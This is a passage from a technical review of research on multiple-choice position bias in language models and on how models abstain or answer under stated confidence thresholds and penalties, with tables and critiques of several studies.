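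This bias could come from an option's letter or from its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately in gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four possible positions of the right answer. It fell from 5.5 points to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option in full. When they shuffled the letters instead, so that C might label the first option, it was still 5.1. They concluded that the letters caused most of the bias, though several other models still clearly preferred certain positions.

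The PriDe correction estimates a model's prior preference for each option label by moving the answers between labels. For example, a model might give label A 0.7 and label B 0.3 regardless of the answers attached to them, and give tungsten 0.6 and tantalum 0.4 regardless of their labels.

| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A tantalum, B tungsten | 0.61 | 0.39 |
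| A tungsten, B tantalum | 0.78 | 0.22 |

In the first order the model picks tantalum, although tungsten has the higher probability once the letter preference is removed. Each answer appears once beside each letter, so taking the geometric mean of a letter's probabilities cancels the effect of the answers' content. For A this gives $\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.78} = 0.69$ and for B $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.22} = 0.29$, or 0.70 and 0.30 after rescaling. Dividing the first row by these priors and rescaling again recovers 0.40 for tantalum and 0.60 for tungsten.

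The method does not require knowing the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior from about 5% of the questions and applied it to the rest, and an estimate from one subject worked reasonably well on others. The model had little confidence in most of the answers that changed, as one would expect if habits matter most when the evidence is weak.

PriDe can't remove a model's preference for the wording of an abstention option. Moving "I don't know" from E to A changes its letter and position but not its wording, so any preference for the phrase is counted in the "belief" part of the product. Measuring that preference requires changing the words.

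Newer models have weaker position habits, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put all the correct MMLU answers in the same position, tried each position in turn, and recorded the gap between the best and worst positions.

| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
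| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The figures for direct answers support this only loosely, since DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning reduces the bias more consistently than size does, and they found DeepSeek-V3.2 almost unbiased when it reasoned at length. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning, and five worked examples increased Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English to 56.9 points. A test that always lists "I don't know" last may therefore still be measuring how the model treats the last option.

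Accuracy alone may not reveal a preference for one answer letter. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers scored 84% on 50 questions, but it chose D 22 times and A and B only 8 times each. *PageRecall* then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote. On a separate development set, this changed two answers, both from wrong to right. The sample is tiny, but counting how often a system picks each letter takes little effort.

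These habits may come partly from training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and suggests that the language model could learn the bias from them.

### Answering from the options alone

The content of the options can also help a model choose the correct answer, even without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, hid the questions of three benchmarks from four models, which still beat a majority-guess baseline in 11 of 12 cases. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) cautions that a model that can answer from the options alone does not necessarily rely on this ability when it can see the question.

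Newer models do well when they see only the answer options. In Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. The written reasoning of three models included some shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but also recalled facts and attempts to work out the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

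Balepur and colleagues also added "I don't know" as an option while keeping the questions hidden, a situation in which a person might well choose it. Accuracy changed by only a few points. GPT-5 Mini, for example, fell from 52.9% to 48.5% on ARC when it reasoned, and GPT-4.1 from 51.8% to 50.8%. They take this as a sign that the models were confident enough to avoid the option. Accuracy can't establish that, because a model that is right half the time could decline every question it would get wrong and still score 50%. Their prompt also told models to use any strategy necessary, which discourages abstaining.

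*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) develops a way to separate evidence in the options from position habits. The tester hides the question, puts the right answer at each position in turn, and averages the scores. Suppose a model picks A 92% of the time, B 4%, C 2% and D 2%, whatever the options contain. It scores 92% when every right answer is at A, and 4%, 2% and 2% when they are at B, C and D. These scores add up to 100%, so their average is 25%, which is chance. Any excess over 25% must come from the content of the options.

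Ovcharov applied this to a Ukrainian exam for judges. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the law, so someone who knows the Civil Code can pick it without reading the question. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on these with the questions hidden, and 26.5 points of excess remained after the correction for position habits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but only because it picked A on 92% of the questions and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters.

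The size of this effect depends on the options. On LEXam, a law benchmark with options such as "i and iii" that refer back to the question, Ovcharov found accuracy no better than chance. When the options do carry evidence, a model that can't see the question may still have a calibrated confidence of 50% in an answer, so picking that answer is not a sign of overconfidence.

### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

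In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ling and colleagues make the most direct case that abstention can be a format habit. They tested three models on two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO, in which a model reads some statements and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. FLD problems are artificial and can need up to 20 steps of deduction, while FOLIO problems are shorter and closer to ordinary language. They took 250 true and 250 false conclusions from each set and ran the models with and without a third answer, "Unknown" for FLD and "Uncertain" for FOLIO.

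| Model | Problems | Accuracy without the option | Abstentions with it | Accuracy with it | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 42.4% | 53.0% | 92% |
| | FOLIO | 87.0% | 19.4% | 75.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 69.4% | 23.2% | 76% |
| | FOLIO | 84.2% | 22.2% | 72.0% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 38.6% | 54.1% | 88% |
| | FOLIO | 88.0% | 15.4% | 79.2% | 94% |

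On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four sets of ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set.

The presentation of the answer options made little difference to the true-or-false results. Labelling the answers A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed it by at most 4.1. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no significant effect.

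Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that the models could have answered. When they removed the abstention option and repeated the problems on which a model had abstained, the model was right about 66% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when they asked why the models had abstained, the models' responses attributed at least 94.6% of the abstentions to the problem being unanswerable, not to the model's inability to answer it.

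### Could the models have answered?

A model can score 66% on a two-way choice and still be unsure of its answers. If it is 66% sure and its threshold for answering is 0.75, it should abstain, and a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer would justify that threshold. Ling and colleagues stated no penalty, so the models missed points by abstaining. Abstaining was a poor choice under plain accuracy scoring, but the models may still have been unsure.

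The size of the accuracy loss also suggests real uncertainty. If a model had been guessing on every problem where it later abstained, abstaining on 34.5% of the problems would cost it half that share, or 17 points. The actual loss was 19.8. If the models did equally well in both runs on the problems they still answered, their accuracy in the first run on the abstained problems was about

$$\frac{19.8}{34.5} = 57\%.$$

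The same calculation gives between 55% and 60% for every row of the table. The 66% in the rerun may be higher because the models had a second attempt and a hint. In their follow-up message, Ling and colleagues included the earlier response, told the model to pay more attention, and said that the problem could be "reasoned out based on objective factors".

They estimate from the 66% that the models knew the answers to at least 32% of the abstained problems. The formula, $2 \times 0.66 - 1$, assumes that a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would produce the same result without knowing any for certain. Higham's work on students favoured graded evidence of that kind over an all-or-nothing model. Even under the all-or-nothing assumption, using 57% instead of 66% lowers the estimate to 14%.

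The paper describes GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD as the clearest evidence that abstention does not reflect real uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had originally answered correctly. But its abstentions seem well placed. It got 76% right on the problems it chose to answer, and when it had to answer the problems it had abstained on, it got 52.5% right, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

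In every row of the table, selective accuracy is higher than accuracy without the option, whereas abstaining at random would leave it unchanged. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps. When asked three more times about the problems they had abstained on, they abstained every time on about two-thirds of them. Ling and colleagues rightly conclude from this that the abstentions are not random noise. But a model that was unsure about particular problems would also abstain on them repeatedly.

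### "Unknown" as an answer to a logic problem

In FLD and FOLIO, "Unknown" is also a standard label. It means that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so it is a "cannot be determined" option, not an admission of ignorance. Ling and colleagues left problems with this label out of the main test, but their prompt with the option asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" given the facts, so adding the option changed a two-way problem into a three-way one.

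This matters most when a model fails to find a proof. If the answer must be true or false, the model can only guess. If "undetermined" is also an option, failing to find a proof is evidence for that answer, and a model that chooses it has made a logical error. If the model later explains that the problem was unanswerable, that is consistent with its answer, and the model need not be denying its own ability.

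On a separate set of problems for which "Unknown" was correct, the models chose it 85.1% of the time. Treating this as the hit rate and the 34.5% as the false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity of 1.44 and a criterion of −0.32. The models could tell undetermined problems from the others moderately well, but leaned towards "Unknown". A model could score well on both measures without recognising its own errors, because they describe skill and bias in judging proofs.

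The comparison with four-option questions has a related weakness. Ling and colleagues added "E. Unknown" to these questions without changing the instruction or defining the word, so the two conditions differ in more than format. Still, difficulty alone does not easily explain the contrast. On LogiQA, a four-option reasoning benchmark, GPT-5.4-nano got only half of the questions right but abstained on just 5.6% of them, so its low abstention rate did not mean that it knew the answers.

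### Reasoning traces, layers and training

Ling and colleagues argue that the models worked out the right answer and then replaced it with "Unknown" at the last step. To test this, they ran a separate classifier on the conclusion of each reasoning trace. Across all problems, the classifier failed to recover the right answer from 34.4% of traces without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy.

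On the problems where the models abstained, by contrast, 40.6% of the traces pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier also failed more often on these problems when the models had the option to abstain than when they didn't (59.4% against 49.7%). The option seems to have changed the models' reasoning, perhaps by letting them stop looking for a proof sooner. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the traces alone do not establish that the models had a right answer for the abstention to replace.

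One of Ling and colleagues' examples also weakens their case. Its premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either human or a phone. If he can't be both, the claim that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning left out that Jack must be human. It concluded that the claim didn't follow because he might not be a phone, and the model answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say this reasoning matches the correct label, "False". But a claim that doesn't follow from the premises can still be true, so the reasoning supports "Uncertain".

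Their evidence about layers comes from applying a logit lens to three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. A logit lens converts a model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. When the prompt included the option, "Unknown" rose relative to the other two answers mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The average gain in those layers was 13.9 logits for the version trained on example responses to instructions, 4.7 for the base version and 0.6 for a version trained only by reinforcement learning.

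Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override that instruction tuning creates. But the prompt without the option asked for one of two words, while the prompt with it introduced "Unknown" and explained when to use it. A model that follows instructions should give "Unknown" more probability with the second prompt, and the instruction-tuned version should show the largest increase. They also note that they didn't look for the correct answer in the earlier layers.

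Tests on four sizes of Gemma 4 give better evidence about training. At the two smallest sizes, instruction-tuned models abstained more than their base versions, and on FLD each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. The gap nearly closed at the two largest sizes, partly because the larger base models abstained more. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards abstention in the same way whether a problem is unanswerable or hard but answerable. That could explain the gap in the small models, but not why larger base models abstained more, which may reflect a growing ability to use a third label.

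The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of the three main models. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that hosts them on its own machines, and say these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### The random-word control

The most informative experiment replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", so the choices might be "True", "False" and "Cerulean". The models chose these words nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown", with rates that differed by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. In more than 95% of these responses, the models wrote out the word as their answer, and one explained, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

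This result holds up against the objections to the other experiments. It rules out the possibility that the models were only reacting to the word "Unknown", since they kept abstaining without it. It also shows that a tester can't learn what a model means by an option from its wording alone, because the models used "Cerulean", a word that doesn't suggest self-knowledge, in much the same way as "Unknown".

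Ling and colleagues call the extra option itself the root cause. The control doesn't establish that, because the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and "Cerulean" was the only option left for "undetermined". Their four-option questions also had an extra option, but no instruction gave it a role, and the models seldom picked it. Models also tend to avoid another opt-out, "none of the above", even when it is correct.

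A stricter control would keep the instruction "true or false" and add "Cerulean" as an answer option without mentioning a third possibility. If models still picked it on a third of the problems, an extra option with no stated meaning would be enough to produce abstentions. If they stopped, the word "undetermined" in the earlier instruction must have given the option its meaning.

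## How models respond to abstention instructions and stated penalties

Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know" and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The instruction does not specify how confident the model must be to answer, so the threshold depends on the model.

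In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold and scoring rule to each question's prompt. The model is told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ and "I don't know" earns nothing. Students taking India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT were told about penalties in much the same way. Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to established benchmarks, including programming tests, because a separate hallucination test would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

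Kalai and colleagues also argue that a hidden penalty makes it impossible to say which model is best, because a higher penalty favours models that abstain more often. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting its answers, and testers can choose the thresholds arbitrarily, even at random. They call this ability behavioural calibration and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

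The version published in *Nature* in 2026 states the rule as a reward. The model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below $t$, and an abstention earns a fraction $t$ of the credit for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues tested this rule on four leading models of the time using SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains. The scores below are on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0.

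| Model | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 | Highest possible accuracy on answered questions at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

The last column follows from the scores. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model with coverage $k$ and selective accuracy $a$ scores $k(10a - 9)$. Coverage cannot exceed 1, so a score of −1.50 requires $a$ to be 0.75 or less. The models were supposed to answer only when they were more than 90% likely to be right, but at least a fifth of their answers were wrong.

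### Whether a larger penalty produces more abstention

Earlier tests found even weaker responses. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, stated the points for right and wrong answers, and let the models refuse by answering "N". When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.89. When a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, that threshold falls to 0.11, so a model should never refuse, since the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25.

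They also tried an extreme rule on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, the models still refused some questions. Stating the points barely improved their scores. With a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score was −3.66 when the rule wasn't stated and −3.47 when it was, while refusing every question would have scored 0.

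Wang and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, with RiskEval, a framework that varies the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. This raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99, but abstention rates barely changed. On GPQA and on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, the models answered nearly everything even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained on many questions. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

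Wang and colleagues report that decisions to answer or abstain mostly agreed with stated confidence up to a penalty of 5 and much less from 10 upwards, which they describe as a transition to unstable behaviour. A model that answers every question would produce the same drop. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.83 at a penalty of 5 to 0.91 at 10, and nine of the ten models had an average stated confidence on HLE below 0.91. Their answers stopped agreeing with their confidence because the threshold had risen above it.

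Both studies gave zero points for abstaining and varied the points for answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the reward for abstaining. Their prompt tells the model to state its confidence, lists the payoffs and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They tested it mainly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been right.

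If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The table shows the results of this formula for the payoffs given to GPT-5 mini. It also lists sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$), calculated from the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that the model withheld.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | $d'$ | $c$ |
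|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% | 1.23 | +0.66 |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% | 1.32 | +0.91 |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% | 1.25 | +0.69 |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% | 1.22 | −0.15 |

The model's decisions hardly changed when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, although at 100 it should not have given any answer it was less than 99% sure of. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of the answers that were right. It should have abstained every time, because no answer could earn more than 1 point.

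Sensitivity is almost the same in every row. The payoffs changed how readily GPT-5 mini abstained, but not how well it picked out its wrong answers. Zong and colleagues report that abstention quality improves as they add parts to the prompt. Their measure is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which depends on readiness to abstain as well as sensitivity. Adding the principles to the first row's payoffs raised this measure from 0.38 to 0.44, while $d'$ stayed at about 1.2. Llama-3-8B's sensitivity did improve. Its $d'$ was 1.34 with the full prompt, compared with 0.70 when Zong and colleagues ranked its answers by stated confidence and withheld the same number.

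### Offering a way to abstain

Permission to abstain can have a larger effect on how often models answer than any stated point values. When Zong and colleagues only told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Without that instruction, all three answered at least 96%.

Moon, in a single-author preprint, tried to separate the effect of such permission from the effect of the threshold. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 short factual questions from PopQA and a similar set, TriviaQA, each model saw the *Nature* version of the rule either alone or followed by "Reply with only your answer, or with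 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

| Model | Prompt | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Without the line | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| | With the line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Without the line | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
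| | With the line | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| | With the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

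The line names the abstention reply and limits the model to a short response. Moon tested these two features separately, as far as the wording allowed, at a threshold of 0.75. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while permitting "I don't know" without stating a threshold produced 55%. This suggests that the line's effect comes from naming the reply. Abstention was 24% when the 0.75 threshold was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% in two paraphrases. A tester could therefore change the abstention rate far more by rewording the rule than by changing the threshold.

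All 12 checkpoints scored below constant abstention at a threshold of 0.75 when they saw the rule alone. OLMo 2 32B scored well above it, at +0.33, and its abstention rate and score imply that about 88% of its answers were right. But it abstained almost equally often at every threshold, and the same decisions would have lost points at 0.9. A good score at one threshold therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold.

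### Inconsistent decisions across thresholds

Using the rule without the added line, Moon also tested five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 for reversals. A reversal occurs when a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. Reversals appeared on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, with an average of 13.5%. The released version of OLMo 3 7B had the highest rate.

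Some of these reversals are due to instability. When Moon gave OLMo 3 the same prompt five times with random sampling, all five decisions agreed on only 45 of 100 questions. The main tests used no random sampling, but changing one number in the prompt could still flip such a finely balanced decision. The reversals show that something other than the threshold was driving many decisions, but not that the model took a higher threshold as encouragement to answer.

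Results also depend on how a tester recognises an abstention, a problem that a lettered option avoids. Without the added line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and a grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions even though their first sentence did not declare one. When Moon counted only first-sentence declarations, reversals almost disappeared in the other three model families but reached 53.7% in one OLMo 3 checkpoint.

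With the added line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mostly because the models declined nearly everything. Constant abstention could comply with the rule, because a model that gives almost every answer a probability below 0.5 should abstain at all of these thresholds. When forced to answer the 483 questions it had declined at 0.5, OLMo 3 was right only 32% of the time. However, the 12 checkpoints had enough information to answer more questions. A threshold of 0.5 on their P(True) values, after correction for calibration, selected 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right.

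### Where the decision goes wrong

To follow a threshold, a model must estimate the probability that its answer is correct, compare it with the threshold and act on the result. Wu and colleagues isolated the comparison by replacing the exam questions with a gamble on one of four choices, worded in 100 ways. Under the rule where an attempt could only lose points, refusals rose from 6–42% to 93–99%. The models could account for the stakes when they didn't also have to answer an exam question.

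They then split the original task into three separate prompts: answer the question, estimate the confidence, and decide from the expected points. With a penalty of 8, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in one prompt barely helped, with an average score of −3.43. Single responses sometimes omitted the expected-points calculation. At 95% confidence and a penalty of 8, answering earns $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$ points on average, but in one sampled response the model declined, saying "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain".

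Separate prompts can't fix a poor confidence estimate. GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA with a penalty of 8, but −1.12 with a penalty of 4. This would happen if it rated many answers between 80% and 89% likely to be correct, because it would then give those answers at the lower penalty but abstain at the higher one. It got only about 52% of the questions right when it answered them all, so ratings in that range would have been badly inflated.

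For 50 questions, Moon also told each model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt showed the model's earlier answer, this probability and the threshold rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 95%, it should answer in both cases. Moon's index measures how much the probability of answering falls as the threshold rises in cases where the model should switch to abstaining, minus any fall in cases where it should still answer. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

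The index gives low scores to gradual responses, so a model with its thresholds in the right places could score only 0.22, or even 0.05, if its probability of answering rose slowly with the supplied chance. OLMo 3's thresholds moved in the right direction but were in the wrong places. For stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain when the supplied chance was 55%, 64% and 68%. Two of the other families gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the supplied number, so their result may partly reflect disbelief in that number. When Moon left out the question and the answer, the average index rose to 0.18, which fits the gambling result.

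Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 applied the threshold much better when given a probability, at 0.46 and 0.31, but this ability did not carry over to their own uncertainty. When they decided about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, a tester can apply it afterwards using the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence, and all ten models scored higher on HLE. The figures below are averages over penalties of 10 or more, rescaled so that different penalties are comparable.

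| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Score with own decisions | Score with threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence but fail to act on it. The table only partly supports this. Even when stated confidence determined whether a model answered, all ten models scored below 0, which is worse than never answering. GPT-5-nano mainly failed by answering despite reporting low confidence. Qwen3-Next-Think reported such high confidence that answering was often consistent with it, and correcting its decisions still left a large loss from poor calibration.

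Moon therefore first corrected the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to the observed share of right answers. Each model's forced answer then counted only if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold. The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the reward scale, in points gained per question over always abstaining.

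| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Coverage with the external threshold | Gain with the line | Gain with the external threshold | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, but the method guarantees this. The clear gain is at 0.5, where the models answered far more questions with the external threshold. When Moon compared equal numbers of questions from the two methods, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

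The correction also depended on having graded answers to similar questions. Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where the questions are harder. At a threshold of 0.75, the models then answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. Their score implies that only about half of those answers were right. When the curve was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the method was too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Refitting a rising curve doesn't change which answers rank highest, so the change of dataset harmed the method's calibration but not its ranking.

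### Training models to follow a threshold

Moon then tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated threshold by training it further on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. In the training examples, the model answered when its corrected P(True) was above the threshold and otherwise said "I don't know". The examples used only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, and 1% at 0.75. Moon suspects the model failed to interpolate between the two training thresholds, the higher of which required abstaining almost every time.

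A second version, trained on thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions reversed on only 0.1% of questions. It beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, in which its decisions at each unseen threshold had to match the external threshold at that value better than at neighbouring values. This version was also trained on 50% more examples, and in only one run, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

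The first version probably learned which questions are generally hard, since copying another model's pattern of confidence worked about as well as copying OLMo 3's own. Qwen2.5-7B did benefit from its own labels, but the margin was small and came from a single run. Its trained version beat constant abstention at 0.75.

After training to state better confidence estimates, OLMo 3 reported 29% for at least 98.9% of its answers in two of three runs. This reduced its average overconfidence and improved its Brier score, much as Model X could look calibrated by giving one number for everything, but the number was useless for choosing which questions to answer. The same training gave usable results on Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure on OLMo 3 is weak evidence of what training can achieve.

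### Why the studies disagree

The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose, while most of the models in Moon's test did not. Wording can't explain the difference, because Moon copied Kalai's rule and also tried it on 200 questions from a revised SimpleQA. As the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the abstention rates of four small models changed by between −3.0 and +1.5 points. Model ability is a likelier explanation. In three of Moon's model families, the larger version responded more to a threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose.

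The models in RiskEval were much stronger than Moon's but barely responded to the penalty, so ability does not fully explain the difference. RiskEval's prompt gave the penalty in points, so the models had to work out the threshold. HLE is also exceptionally hard, and most of the models claimed high confidence on it. That confidence alone justifies answering at moderate penalties.

The different results for rewards and penalties are harder to reconcile. GPT-5 mini responded strongly to the reward for abstaining, but in Moon's prompts, where that reward rises with the threshold, increasing it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The size of the change may also matter, since Zong and colleagues multiplied the reward by 100, while raising Moon's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles it.

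Ceiling effects explain some of Moon's flat results, since models that already abstain on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 can't abstain much more. But four of the larger models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the added line, and a higher threshold never raised their rates by more than 3.4 points. There is good evidence that open models of this size respond weakly to the threshold on short factual questions. That finding shouldn't be extended to frontier systems, where thinner evidence suggests that models do respond, but not enough.

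### What a threshold sweep can show

A threshold sweep gives a model the same questions at several thresholds and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This controls for a habit of picking "I don't know", which should produce the same abstention rate at every threshold. When a model's decisions are consistent, a sweep can also show how often the answers it stopped giving would have been right. Moon's coverage figures and scores for 1,000 questions allow this calculation for the OLMo 3 version trained on four thresholds, using the original model's forced answers.

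| The model stops answering between | Questions | Right if answered | Range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 101 | 27% | 30–40% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 265 | 36% | 40–50% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 83 | 43% | 50–60% |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 121 | 65% | 60–70% |

The implied confidence is in the right order but somewhat too high in the first three rows, although chance could explain the excess in the first row. A single abstention rate could not have shown either result. The same calculation would mean little for the untrained OLMo 3, because it reversed its decision on two in five questions.

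If the abstention rate stays flat as the stated threshold changes, the model may be ignoring the threshold, or its confidence may lie almost entirely above or below the range tested. Thresholds close to 0 and 1 help to distinguish these cases, as does a separate measure of confidence. A rising abstention rate is not conclusive either, because a higher threshold could make the model more cautious in general, so that it abstains regardless of how likely its answers are to be right. To rule that out, the tester needs to make the model answer the questions it declined.

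The sweep also works only if the model's confidence and its way of abstaining stay the same from one prompt to the next. Neither stayed the same for the model in the table. It answered about 5% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

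## Whether abstention follows the model's own confidence

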